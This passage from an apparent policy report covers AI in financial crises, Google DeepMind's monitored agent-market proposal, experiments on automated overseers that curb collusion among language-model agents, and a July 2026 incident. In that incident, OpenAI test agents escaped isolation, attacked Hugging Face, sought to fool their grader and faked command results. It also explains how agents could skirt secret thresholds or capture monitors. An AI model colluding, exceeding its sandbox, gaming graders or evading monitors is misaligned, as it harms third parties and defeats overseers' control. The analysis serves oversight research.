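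The model contains no central bank, but a small extension shows how a promise to lend could prevent a run. In the system with a resilience of 0.35, where half the investors are AI systems, the critical level is 0.40, so investors run. If the central bank commits in advance to replace the money withdrawn by up to 10% of investors, the system can withstand a run of 0.45, which is above the critical level. Investors who know this stay, and the central bank may never have to lend anything. If the central bank instead agreed to the same loans only after a two-hour meeting, investors who expected a collapse within the hour would ignore them and run. Deposit insurance works the same way, because customers who know they will be repaid have little reason to rush to withdraw their money.

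The promise of automatic lending also limits what speculators can gain. Suppose a fund's AI could sell a share at $100 and buy it back after a collapse, and the trade costs $12 per share in total. If the price falls to $70, the fund makes $18. If the lending stops the fall at $90, the fund loses $2, so it has no reason to join the attack. Danielsson and Uthemann argue more generally that AI systems won't coordinate on strategies that pay only if prices fall further than the central bank will allow.

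Automatic crisis lending depends on the central bank offering enough money and on investors trusting the offer. It also depends on why a bank is in trouble. A loan helps a bank that owns good assets but cannot sell them quickly. If the assets have lost their value, a loan cannot save the bank and may only give better-informed creditors time to withdraw their money at public expense. A committee spends much of its meeting telling these two cases apart, which an indicator based on prices can't do.

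Firms may also try to push the market to a published threshold. If cheap loans become available when an index falls to 90 and it stands at 91, a firm that wants a loan has a reason to sell a little more. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, acknowledges that a poorly designed facility would allow this. The incentive to sell near the threshold should be weaker than it was under China's circuit breaker, because a halt threatens to trap investors, while a loan removes their need to sell. A central bank could weaken it further by using an average of several indicators over some minutes, but this would slow its response.

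The more familiar objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. A bank that is certain of a loan in every panic can keep less cash and borrow more in good times. If all banks do this, the system becomes less resilient, and the central bank has to promise more lending to achieve the same effect.

Danielsson and Uthemann propose setting the terms beforehand, including what collateral a borrower must pledge and how large a "haircut" to apply. With a 10% haircut, a bank that pledges bonds worth $100 million receives $90 million. If the bank fails and its bonds sell for only $85 million, the central bank loses $5 million. A high interest rate would also discourage banks from relying on the facility. These protections are sensible, but the central bank must value the collateral during a panic, when market prices are least reliable. A haircut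 large enough to cover the worst case would reduce how much banks can borrow when they most need to.

Defenders of automatic lending can also reply that discretion doesn't eliminate moral hazard. Central banks traditionally keep their intentions vague so that nobody can count on a rescue, but large banks may well expect one anyway. An explicit promise lets the authorities charge for it and attach conditions. This argument is good when applied to banks, which regulators already supervise closely, but much weaker for funds that would gain access without comparable rules. Firms take extra risk because of the promise whether or not anyone ever draws on it, so the fact that a successful promise rarely costs anything is a weaker defence.

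### AI in an unfamiliar crisis

Danielsson and Uthemann themselves raise the most serious doubt about an authority's AI. Firms and authorities come to trust AI on routine tasks and give it more important ones, until it has to make a decision for which it is unprepared. Danielsson and Uthemann call this "AI wrong-way risk" because AI is least reliable when the stakes are highest.

They give several reasons. Serious crises are rare, about one in 43 years by Danielsson's figure, so there is little to learn from. Authorities repair the weakness behind each crisis, and the next one starts somewhere else. Before 2008, nobody had collected some of the data that would have revealed the danger, and the law prevented authorities from combining much of the rest. The outcome also depends on how politicians, bank executives and central bankers react, which they often don't know themselves until they are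 in a crisis. Even the goal may be unclear, since a government may have to choose between saving a bank and sparing taxpayers.

Part of this argument is out of date. Danielsson and Uthemann describe AI as a recogniser of historical patterns, which fits a system trained on market prices better than it fits recent general-purpose models that can work through unfamiliar problems. But no model can look up a decision that a finance minister has not yet made. People lack that information too, so the argument shows that a fast answer may be a poor one, not that a committee would do better. Danielsson mentions that the Bank of Canada estimated in January 2025 that American tariffs of 25% would reduce output by 6%. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, built its own economic model in 12 seconds and estimated 4%, with a range from 1% to 8%. An official deciding how much to lend would learn little from so wide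 a range.

Wrong-way risk is a bigger problem for the second kind of facility, where AI chooses the intervention, than for the first. A fixed rule to lend against good collateral can work without an explanation of the crisis, just as the E-Mini's five-second pause did not depend on knowing who was selling. But whoever writes the rule still has to pick an indicator that will move in time to trigger the lending.

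Danielsson doubts that a simpler remedy, a kill switch that turns off the firms' AI, would work. An exchange can suspend trading because all orders pass through it, but a bank that manages its cash with AI may be unable to make payments without it, and the failure would spread to the firms the bank owes. AI systems at many institutions interact, so stopping some may disrupt the others. Investors' AI might also anticipate a shutdown and act before it, or move its trades to a market without a halt. These arguments come from a lecture, not from tests, and they apply most strongly to switching off everything. A switch that blocked only new sales above a certain size would let payments continue, but firms could still rush to sell before it took effect.

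The authorities would also need AI good enough to keep up with the firms. Danielsson and Uthemann (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025) estimate that a high-quality private system costs hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. They expect most authorities to rely on outside companies, and they recommend domestic ones, which an authority can control more easily than foreign suppliers. Open models that an authority runs on its own computers would be easier to inspect but probably less capable.

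Access to foreign AI can change abruptly. Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability* reports that the US government at one point restricted Anthropic's Mythos model to US nationals. A European central bank whose emergency lending depended on such a model would have needed a replacement immediately. Even a domestic company might also supply the banks that the central bank monitors. The central bank and those banks might then misread a crisis in the same way, and the company would have a commercial interest in how strictly its customers were supervised.

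### What authorities have done since 2025

Authorities have so far put more effort into studying AI than into giving it powers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the major economies, reported in October 2025 on how authorities could monitor AI in finance. Many authorities were still at an early stage of this monitoring and had trouble collecting data, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025). Their monitoring falls some way short of the register that Danielsson and Uthemann want.

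The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank rejected the charge in a letter published in April 2026, pointing to its scenario analysis and simulations (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). It is working with foreign counterparts on how AI agents might affect trading, and its tests will focus on herding, where many agents sell together (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record support for simulating crises over trying to forecast specific outcomes, which fits the argument that the next crisis will be unlike the last.

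Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told a European Central Bank forum that having a human in the loop for every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. The Bank is also researching kill switches, if the OECD's AI-generated summary *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026) is correct.

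The FSB has moved towards more human approval inside firms. In June 2026 it proposed 12 "sound practices" for the boards and managers of financial institutions (FSB 2026). A guide by the law firm Skadden, *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), suggests that each institution keep a central inventory of its AI. Such an inventory could feed a register, but on its own it does not show which suppliers many firms share. The campaign group Better Markets made a related point in its *Response to Consultation*, which called the FSB's list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution".

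The final version appeared on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB asks for closer human oversight where the risk is higher and for clear triggers that make an agent seek a person's approval. The FSB also dropped advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

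Neither the Bank of England's simulations nor the FSB's practices provide for automatic lending. The FSB has been cautious about public money in general. Its *Thematic peer review on public sector backstop funding mechanisms* (2026) examined how countries ensure that funding for large failing banks is temporary and a last resort. Automatic lending would start much earlier in a crisis, before anyone had established that a bank was failing.

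The FSB's advice on human approval does not directly contradict Danielsson and Uthemann, because it applies to the firms that might run, not to the central bank's lending. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that human involvement in the official response could be counterproductive, since investors who expect a slow rescue have more reason to run. But under their own formula, delay inside the firms helps. If human approval reduced an AI system's chance of getting out in time to 0.6, the same as a human's, θ* would return to 0.30 however many investors used AI. However, approval would also slow the purchases that might steady prices after a small shock.

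The larger difficulty is that every firm would have to accept the delay. A firm that skipped the approval would exit first, and Danielsson and Uthemann expect competition to push firms to skip it. The FSB's practices do not create a new international standard, so a bank that follows them cannot be sure its rivals will do the same.

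## Google DeepMind's plan for monitored agent markets, and experiments with automated overseers

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes partly closed markets in which AI agents trade services with one another. The markets would log the agents' transactions, and automatic monitors could slow or stop trading. Agents would have to follow the rules to trade at all, so competitors couldn't gain an advantage by skipping them.

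The main concern of Tomašev and colleagues is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any task that people routinely perform. Most safety research assumes that AGI will be a single system, which its developer can test before release. Tomašev and colleagues think it could instead emerge from many narrower agents that share out work, which they call "patchwork AGI". In their example, several agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a coordinating agent combines the results.

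If a group like this became dangerous, the danger would be an aggregate effect, and no developer would have built or tested the group as a whole. The case for monitored markets doesn't depend on AGI, though, because Tomašev and colleagues also want to prevent more ordinary joint harms, such as price-fixing and sudden crashes.

### Entry rules and four layers of defence

The plan has four layers: market design, baseline safety for each agent, monitoring and oversight, and outside regulation. Market design covers the rules of trade, including fees, penalties and automatic pauses. Each agent would have to meet safety standards, such as having a reliable off-switch, before entering the market. Software and trained overseers would look for harms that the rules had not prevented, while governments, courts and insurers would enforce standards and settle liability.

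Tomašev and colleagues expect each of the four layers to fail sometimes and count on the layers failing for different reasons. If each layer misses one dangerous event in ten and the misses are independent, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four. But if every layer relies on the same transaction log, and one dangerous event in a hundred leaves no trace in the log, at least one in a hundred gets through.

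Controlled channels would separate the market from the internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would receive outside data through approved gateways, and a person would check consequential outputs, such as payments, before they took effect. Tomašev and colleagues admit that there may be too many outputs for people to check, and that a very capable system might try to overwhelm or manipulate the checkers. They also see no way to seal the market completely, because its economic value comes from agents' ability to affect the outside world.

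Each agent would have a cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner, and so would any agents it created. A monitor could then add up the activity of one owner's agents, even if the owner had split a large order among 500 of them. Changing identity to escape a penalty would also be harder. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) points out that a developer can copy a punished agent, alter it slightly and release it as a new one at almost no cost. A penalty attached to the owner would still apply, unless the owner could avoid it by registering another company.

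These rules bind only the agents inside the market. Safety checks take time and computing power, so an agent that runs them may lose business to one elsewhere that doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues hope buyers will pay more for certified agents, and they want international agreements that leave no havens for unsafe ones. Without such agreements, owners could move their agents out of the market to avoid the delay, just as banks could skip human approval.

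### What the monitors would measure

The simplest indicator is the frequency of transactions. A sudden rise may mean that agents are reacting to one another faster than anyone intended. Monitors would also track the rate at which agents create new tools and the concentration of resources, for example when one group of agents acquires an unusual share of the computing power.

Dependencies are harder to see. Suppose 3,000 companies use 50 different purchasing agents, and all 50 get their prices from the same data service. Each company knows only its own supplier, but a monitor that traced the flow of information would show that one faulty service could mislead all 3,000. The register of banks' AI that Danielsson and Uthemann want would reveal the same kind of shared weakness, but it would rely on firms' reports, while the monitor would use live records.

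A monitor would find tightly linked groups by treating the market as a network, with agents as points and their exchanges as lines. If 40 of the 45 possible pairs among ten agents exchange work every day, but only one pair in a thousand does across the whole market, the ten may be acting as a unit. Tomašev and colleagues are particularly interested in stable groups that also gather resources and suddenly solve harder problems. Such a group could be the beginning of a patchwork AGI. Existing methods for finding tightly linked groups come from the study of human social networks and would need to change, because agents, unlike people, can delete themselves, return as copies or create assistants in the middle of a conversation.

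A dense group may also be harmless. The ten agents might belong to an accounting firm that uses them as a team. Idowu and colleagues list distinguishing useful cooperation from harmful collusion as an open problem, because the difference depends on context. Network analysis is therefore better suited to helping overseers decide where to look than to triggering penalties by itself.

Tomašev and colleagues give no numerical thresholds for these indicators and say that many of their measures still need development. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), another design for an agent economy, also leaves its thresholds to later experiments. It warns that lax thresholds undermine safety and strict ones restrict trade.

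### From higher fees to a general pause

Tomašev and colleagues want the automatic response to match the size of the problem. At first, the monitor might raise transaction fees or limit how many requests the fastest agents can send, possibly in only one part of the market. In a more serious case, it could pause all activity except essential services. They also mention quarantine for individual agents, quotas on computing power, and an emergency switch for risky functions such as tools that let agents modify themselves.

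A fee can discourage activity that is worthwhile only because it costs almost nothing. If an agent expects to earn a tenth of a cent from each of 10,000 speculative offers, a fee of one cent per offer turns a $10 profit into a $90 loss. Someone buying a $50 service would hardly notice the same fee. But it would also do little to deter an agent in a panic that expects to save hundreds of dollars by acting first.

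After an automatic halt, the system would escalate the anomaly for analysis. Full operation could resume once the analysts had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. Tomašev and colleagues do not specify who these analysts would be. They call for independent, certified human overseers with authority to intervene, but they also think automated systems may need the power to stop agents, because people are too slow. Having a human decide when to resume would fit this plan well, but they do not explicitly require it.

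A hypothetical surge shows how the steps could work together. Suppose 20,000 agents buy computing time in a market that normally handles 10,000 transactions a minute. At 10:00 a large supplier announces that it will have less to sell that afternoon. Each agent sensibly reserves spare capacity elsewhere. Prices rise. Other agents interpret this as a sign of shortage and reserve more. The number of transactions doubles every two minutes.

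| Time | Transactions a minute | Automatic response | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months earlier | 10,000 | None | Set the thresholds and list the essential services |
| 10:02 | 20,000 | Raise the fee and alert the overseers | None required, but overseers may intervene |
| 10:06 | 40,000 | Limit the 300 busiest agents | None required, but overseers may intervene |
| 10:14 | 80,000 | Pause all but essential services and escalate | Begin the analysis |
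| 10:50 | Essential services only | Maintain the pause | Classify the surge as hoarding and cap each owner's reservations |
| 11:00 | Rising gradually | Readmit agents in groups | Approve the restart |

In this example, the higher fee slows growth to one doubling every four minutes, and the limits on the busiest agents slow it further, to one every eight. Without these measures, the market would have reached 80,000 transactions a minute at 10:06, four minutes after the alert. The overseers have 12 minutes instead. If they understand the problem quickly, they could cap reservations and avoid the general pause. Otherwise, the monitor automatically pauses the market at 10:14.

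The overseers use the other indicators to find the cause. If most reservations came from one owner, the overseers would suspect an attempt to corner the market. If the agents all used the same forecasting tool, the overseers would check it for a fault. Here the reservations come from thousands of owners with no unusual links. Every agent has done what its principal wanted, so the overseers have nobody to expel and must change a rule that applies to everyone.

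Choosing the essential services, months earlier, may be just as contentious. A hospital's agents probably belong on the list, but many owners would claim that theirs do too. A pause in one part of the market can also disrupt the parts that depend on it, as happened in August 2015 when trading halts in individual shares disrupted funds.

Restarting could set off the surge again if all 20,000 agents returned at 11:00 with the orders they could not place during the pause. The agents might also retain bad habits in their memories. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes tests of agents that had fallen into the habit of approving each other's work without evidence. They did so again in 50 of 60 verdicts, compared with 5 of 60 for agents whose memories had been wiped. The habitual approvers did tell an auditor that the evidence had never arrived, so overseers might learn something by questioning agents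 before readmitting them. Wiping every agent's memory would be more thorough, but it would also destroy records that their owners need.

### Thresholds that agents cannot see

Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to "skirt precisely below static thresholds", for example by spreading out a burst of transactions to avoid triggering a pause. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. They propose changing the measures over time and hiding the exact triggers from market participants, an approach they compare to a financial audit.

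Suppose a monitor limits any agent that sends more than 100 requests a minute. If that threshold is public, an agent trying to do as much as possible will send 99 or 100. If the monitor instead picks a secret threshold at random between 60 and 140 each morning, an agent that sends 99 requests a minute will exceed it on almost half of days. An agent that would lose a lot by being limited would stay closer to 60.

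The threshold has to change as well as stay secret. An agent could find a fixed threshold in this range in at most seven attempts by trying 100, then 80 or 120 depending on the result, and so on. An owner with several agents could divide the attempts among them and accept a few short penalties in exchange for the information.

Secrecy could also prevent the kind of rush that China's circuit breaker may have caused, because agents would not know how close a pause was. But secrecy would not suit emergency lending, which has to be public to calm investors.

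But secret thresholds make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the monitor is fair than a stock exchange's published ones do. The owner of an agent that hit a secret threshold can't tell whether it was reasonable or whether other owners faced the same one. After a harmful pause, the operator could cite a threshold that nobody else had seen. Honest owners would also keep their agents well below where they thought the threshold was likely to be, so the market would lose some useful activity.

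An operator could reduce these problems by publishing what it measures and how it chooses thresholds, and keeping only the current values secret. It could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's values in advance and reveal the values a month later, so that anyone could confirm the operator had not changed them after the event. This would not show that the thresholds were sensible, and agents could study the old values to guess new ones. Independent inspectors would therefore need access to the current values. The proposal allows this, because it hides the triggers only from market participants and calls for several independent bodies with the power to investigate.

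### Capture of the enforcement system

Even a cautious design needs some central enforcement, because somebody has to maintain the directory of identities, protect the log and hold the power to pause. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could capture this infrastructure. A monitor is captured when a party it is meant to watch controls it, or when one principal controls it at the expense of the others. Whoever captured the infrastructure could disable the safeguards, bypass them or use them as a weapon.

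Secret thresholds would make capture harder to detect. For example, a company that runs the market and owns some of the agents in it could limit its own agents to 140 requests a minute and everyone else's to 60. Its competitors would see only that the monitor often stopped their agents.

Capture can also happen without this kind of dishonesty. Idowu and colleagues describe "cognitive capture", in which regulators who work with an industry for years gradually adopt its outlook. Agencies try to prevent it by rotating their staff. An agent market could rotate its human overseers and perhaps alternate between monitors from different suppliers. Alternating monitors would help little, though, if the suppliers had all built on the same model.

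Agents could also influence the people and systems that supervise them. Tomašev and colleagues want human overseers to be protected from manipulation and information overload. They suggest that weaker AI systems might supervise stronger ones, but think this needs more research. In some transactions, an AI judge would decide whether an agent had completed its task and should be paid. An agent could try to manipulate the judge through the work it submits, so the researchers want independent bodies to supply and strictly test these judges.

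Tomašev and colleagues call for "robust socio-technical solutions" to the general problem of capture that keep those in charge accountable and incorruptible, but they don't explain how to achieve this. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an agent economy with separate branches of government, sets out how to select and rotate its human adjudicators but leaves open who governs them. It also acknowledges that a harmful agent economy could use an impressive audit trail to appear legitimate.

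Dividing the power to pause would help somewhat. For example, any one of three independent bodies could pause the market for ten minutes, but a longer pause would need a second body's agreement. A single captured body could then cause brief interruptions, but it could not close the market or prevent the other two from doing so. However, two organisations would have to reach a decision within ten minutes of an emergency, perhaps before either understood it.

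### Fining agents that divide a market

Nobody has built the full DeepMind system, but researchers have tested simpler automated overseers on small groups of agents. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tried to stop language-model agents from colluding in a simulated Cournot market, where firms decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

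The simulation had two firms and two products, and each firm could produce at most 100 units a round. In the scenario in the agents' instructions, one firm pays $40 to make a unit of product A and $50 for product B. In the earlier study that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate, the price of each product was $100 minus half the number of units sold. If the same demand curve applies and the other firm has the opposite costs, each firm would respond to competition by making about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products would sell for about $63, and each firm would make a profit of about $1,444 a round.

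If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it can produce 60 units, sell them at $70 and earn $1,800. Customers pay more and get less than they would if the firms competed. The firms can keep this up without a secret agreement, because a firm that entered the other's market could earn an extra $200 in the first round but would lose $356 in every later round if the other firm responded by competing. In the earlier study, agents learned to divide markets like this without being told to collude or being able to talk to each other.

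Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rules about collusion. In the second, their instructions contained a fixed ban on collusion, market division and artificially low output, and a warning that someone might be monitoring them. In the third, an automated overseer enforced rules with penalties.

The overseer followed a "governance graph", a public file that lists the statuses a firm can have, the conditions for moving between them and the consequences. A firm in good standing could receive a warning, then a fine, then a suspension. It could recover its standing by competing normally for several rounds. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm had to stop production for a fixed period, such as five rounds. The overseer could impose only penalties that the file allowed, and it recorded each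 one in a log that nobody could edit.

This overseer was a conventional program, not a language model. It checked four signs of coordination against fixed thresholds: firms changing output in the same direction at once, firms' quantities staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. No person took part in individual decisions. On average, the first penalty took effect around the fifth round.

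According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the penalties should deter collusion if

p × S ≥ extra profit from collusion,

where p is the probability that the overseer acts on the evidence and S is the expected cost of the sanction. In the example, collusion earns each firm an extra $356 a round. If the overseer catches one colluding round in four, the sanction has to cost at least $1,424. A fine of 35% would take only $630 of the $1,800 profit, while a fine of 100% would take all of it. The agents need not care about the rules, as long as they respond to profits.

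The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both firms used the same model in half of the runs and different models in the other half. Each condition had 90 runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how far the firms specialised and dominated products compared with a competitive market.

| Result | No rules | Written ban | Automated overseer |
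|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The overseer reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. The written ban had little effect on average, and with two GPT-5 Mini firms the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. A principal who only tells an agent not to collude therefore has little assurance that it won't.

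The overseer did not make the agents fully competitive, however. Every run still scored at least 1, and nearly a quarter showed strong or severe collusion. The overseer intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the suspected coordination had not lasted long enough.

The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the fines. Before every round, the overseer told each firm its current status and how to regain good standing, including advice to diversify its products. Agents under the written ban received the same general text each time. Some of the difference may have come from the overseer's timely, specific advice. This would be useful to know because giving advice takes fewer resources and is less open to abuse than the power to confiscate profits.

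A more serious limitation is that the scores measured much the same things that the overseer punished. In the example, suppose each firm makes 36 units of its cheaper product and 24 of the other. Customers still pay $70, and each firm earns $1,560, more than it would by competing. But the products are less concentrated than in a competitive market, so this collusion would score 0. The overseer might notice that the firms' quantities were similar, but the score would not reflect this. Total profits fell by 16% compared with the runs without rules, which suggests real improvement, although fines may explain part of the fall.

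Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to exploit fixed thresholds and that a market of two firms leaves out much of real competition. In principle anyone could read the rules, and a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), argues that regulators could use a file of these rules to inspect the overseer without access to companies' AI. But the results don't settle whether thresholds can safely be public, because the sample notices to the agents name the types of behaviour under review and omit the thresholds. An agent that knew the exact thresholds might have found it easier to avoid crossing them.

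### Hidden penalties and excessive limits

A smaller experiment, described in Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), tested a penalty that agents didn't know about. Pairs of agents using the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices over 300 rounds. Garra measured the result with an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Without any regulation, agents whose instructions stressed profitability reached 0.57. When their instructions also warned that somebody was monitoring the market, the index fell to 0.24.

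For the hidden penalty, a program estimated how likely a regulator would be to detect the high prices and multiplied this by the firm's accumulated overcharge. It subtracted the result from the firm's profit, and the agent saw only the remainder. The index fell to 0.08. Garra found no clear sign in the agents' written plans that they had recognised the penalty. They charged less because high prices had become less profitable.

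This supports the idea that secret rules can change behaviour, but it also shows why owners might object to them. A real company would want to know why part of its profit had disappeared, and could not challenge a penalty it did not know existed. The program also knew the competitive price exactly, because Garra had chosen the costs and the demand formula. A regulator would have to estimate that price, and could mistakenly punish a firm whose costs had risen. Garra ran each set of instructions only seven times and describes the results as exploratory.

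Two other changes worked at least as well as the penalty. Without any regulation, agents told that lower prices usually increase sales had an index of −0.17, slightly below the competitive level. But a principal who wants high profits has little reason to give that instruction. Garra also added a third seller that charged random prices around the competitive level. The two agents' average prices then fell below the competitive benchmark for the new market in every run. Where competition is weak, letting in another seller may work better than monitoring the existing ones, although Garra notes that this changes the market and could push prices too low.

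Overseers can also be too strict. In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) simulated small groups of honest, opportunistic and hostile agents under controls including fees, random audits and circuit breakers that temporarily excluded an agent. They report that strict control reduced the total benefit to the agents by over 40% without making the system safer.

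Aiersilan and Savitt's simulation gives each transaction a probability of being beneficial, because a pass-or-fail test encourages agents to do just enough to pass. In the baseline settings, a beneficial transaction gives the two parties a combined gain of 2. A harmful one gives them a combined loss of 1 and everyone else a loss of 2. If the probability of benefit is 60%, the parties expect to gain 0.8 (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1), while others expect to lose 0.8 (0.4 × 2). The circuit breaker excludes an agent when the average probability of harm in its transactions crosses a threshold. They found that a very low threshold destroyed much of the market's value, while a moderate one preserved some of it and kept harm to a minimum.

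When agents had to pay for the harm they caused to others, total benefit fell from 262 to −67 but the rate of harm did not change. The main reason is that the agents followed scripts and could not adapt to the charge, so they kept making the same harmful trades and only became poorer. The strict scenario also had different agents and payoffs from the uncontrolled one, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of strictness. The result is a useful warning about poorly chosen thresholds, but it is weak evidence of how language-model agents would respond to them.

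Detecting collusion may be harder outside these simulations, since two firms that raise prices together may be colluding or may both be facing higher costs. Reading the agents' reasoning does not reliably show which is happening. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites research in which that kind of monitoring missed collusion, and proposes testing instead for the enforcement that makes collusion stable. For example, an overseer could have one seller cut its price and see whether the others retaliate, but the overseer would then be intervening in the market before it had proof of wrongdoing.

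The evidence on the circuit breakers in the DeepMind proposal has a larger gap. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of AI trading systems, found no study of how far one compromised language-model agent can move a market where other language-model agents trade. It also found no simulator that combines a shared market, many different agents and a controlled share of compromised ones. Researchers would need such a simulator to test whether a pause designed for human traders works on agents with very different reaction times.

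## The July 2026 agent attack on Hugging Face and how long people took to notice

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, did damage outside any simulation, and the company found out more than a week later. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained control of some of its servers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening.

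The agents were trying to pass the test, ExploitGym, which had 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that research AI risks. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the program that graded them. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked.

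Unlike the car-charging agents in the grid example, these agents knew they were coordinating. They also had a single principal with the authority to stop them all, so nobody had to negotiate a collective decision. That should have made a quick response easier than for most aggregate effects.

### From the first warnings to the discovery

The table combines dates from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and from Wijk and colleagues. Times are in UTC. The "software store" is an internal service from which agents could install software. They turned it into a message board.

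| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message in the software store | Nothing |
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw an agent doing both |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | Responders investigated an alert and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
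| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders investigated another alert, found that agents had gained administrator access, and took the store offline |
| 7 July | Started new runs | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Set up new message boards | Nothing |
| 11 July | Obtained Hugging Face's internal data at 04:38 and ran commands on its servers from 16:07 | Nothing at OpenAI |
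| 12 July | Many stopped at about 01:30, for unknown reasons | Nothing at OpenAI |
| 13 July | Lost access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 16 July | Continued to break into OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 17 July | Continued | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster | OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping the test at 17:37 |
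| 20 July | Lost access to the store | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack itself. It announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent but did not know whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI does not explain what first alerted Hugging Face.

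OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack through the 19 July alert, which concerned unusual use of accounts inside OpenAI. At first, nothing linked the alert to Hugging Face. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. If the agents had stopped once they lost access to Hugging Face, they would not have triggered that alert, and OpenAI might have taken longer to learn what they had done.

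OpenAI received an alert that led it to the agents eight days and seven hours after the first theft of data on 11 July. It took another five and a half hours to begin stopping the test, and during that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. These included credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

If the harmful process instead began with the first message on 12 May, most of the response time came after somebody had noticed. An OpenAI team saw the agents' improper communication about two weeks after that message, and nearly eight more weeks passed before OpenAI stopped the test for good. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. "Failed to act on" fits the warnings of late May and 27 June better than "missed".

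### The monitors that were running

OpenAI had conventional security monitoring in its research systems. Tools of this kind raised the 27 June alert about the network scan and the 19 July alert about the account activity. The 5 July alert came after the software store failed. These monitors tracked computers, networks and accounts, so they could detect the effects of the agents' actions but could not show the agents' plans.

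OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors, AI systems that read the reasoning a model writes as it works. They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the chain-of-thought monitors the company now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is believable because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One reasoned, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." But OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour while investigating this incident, and it gives no false-alarm rate. Finding a known attack in old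 records is easier than recognising a new one among the day's other activity.

A monitor also needs accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found faked command results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed. These were small experiments, and in the cases they examined the faked results were meant to deceive the automatic grader, not people. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the faked results unless the monitors use a different record from the transcripts the investigators received.

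### Reading one run and watching the group

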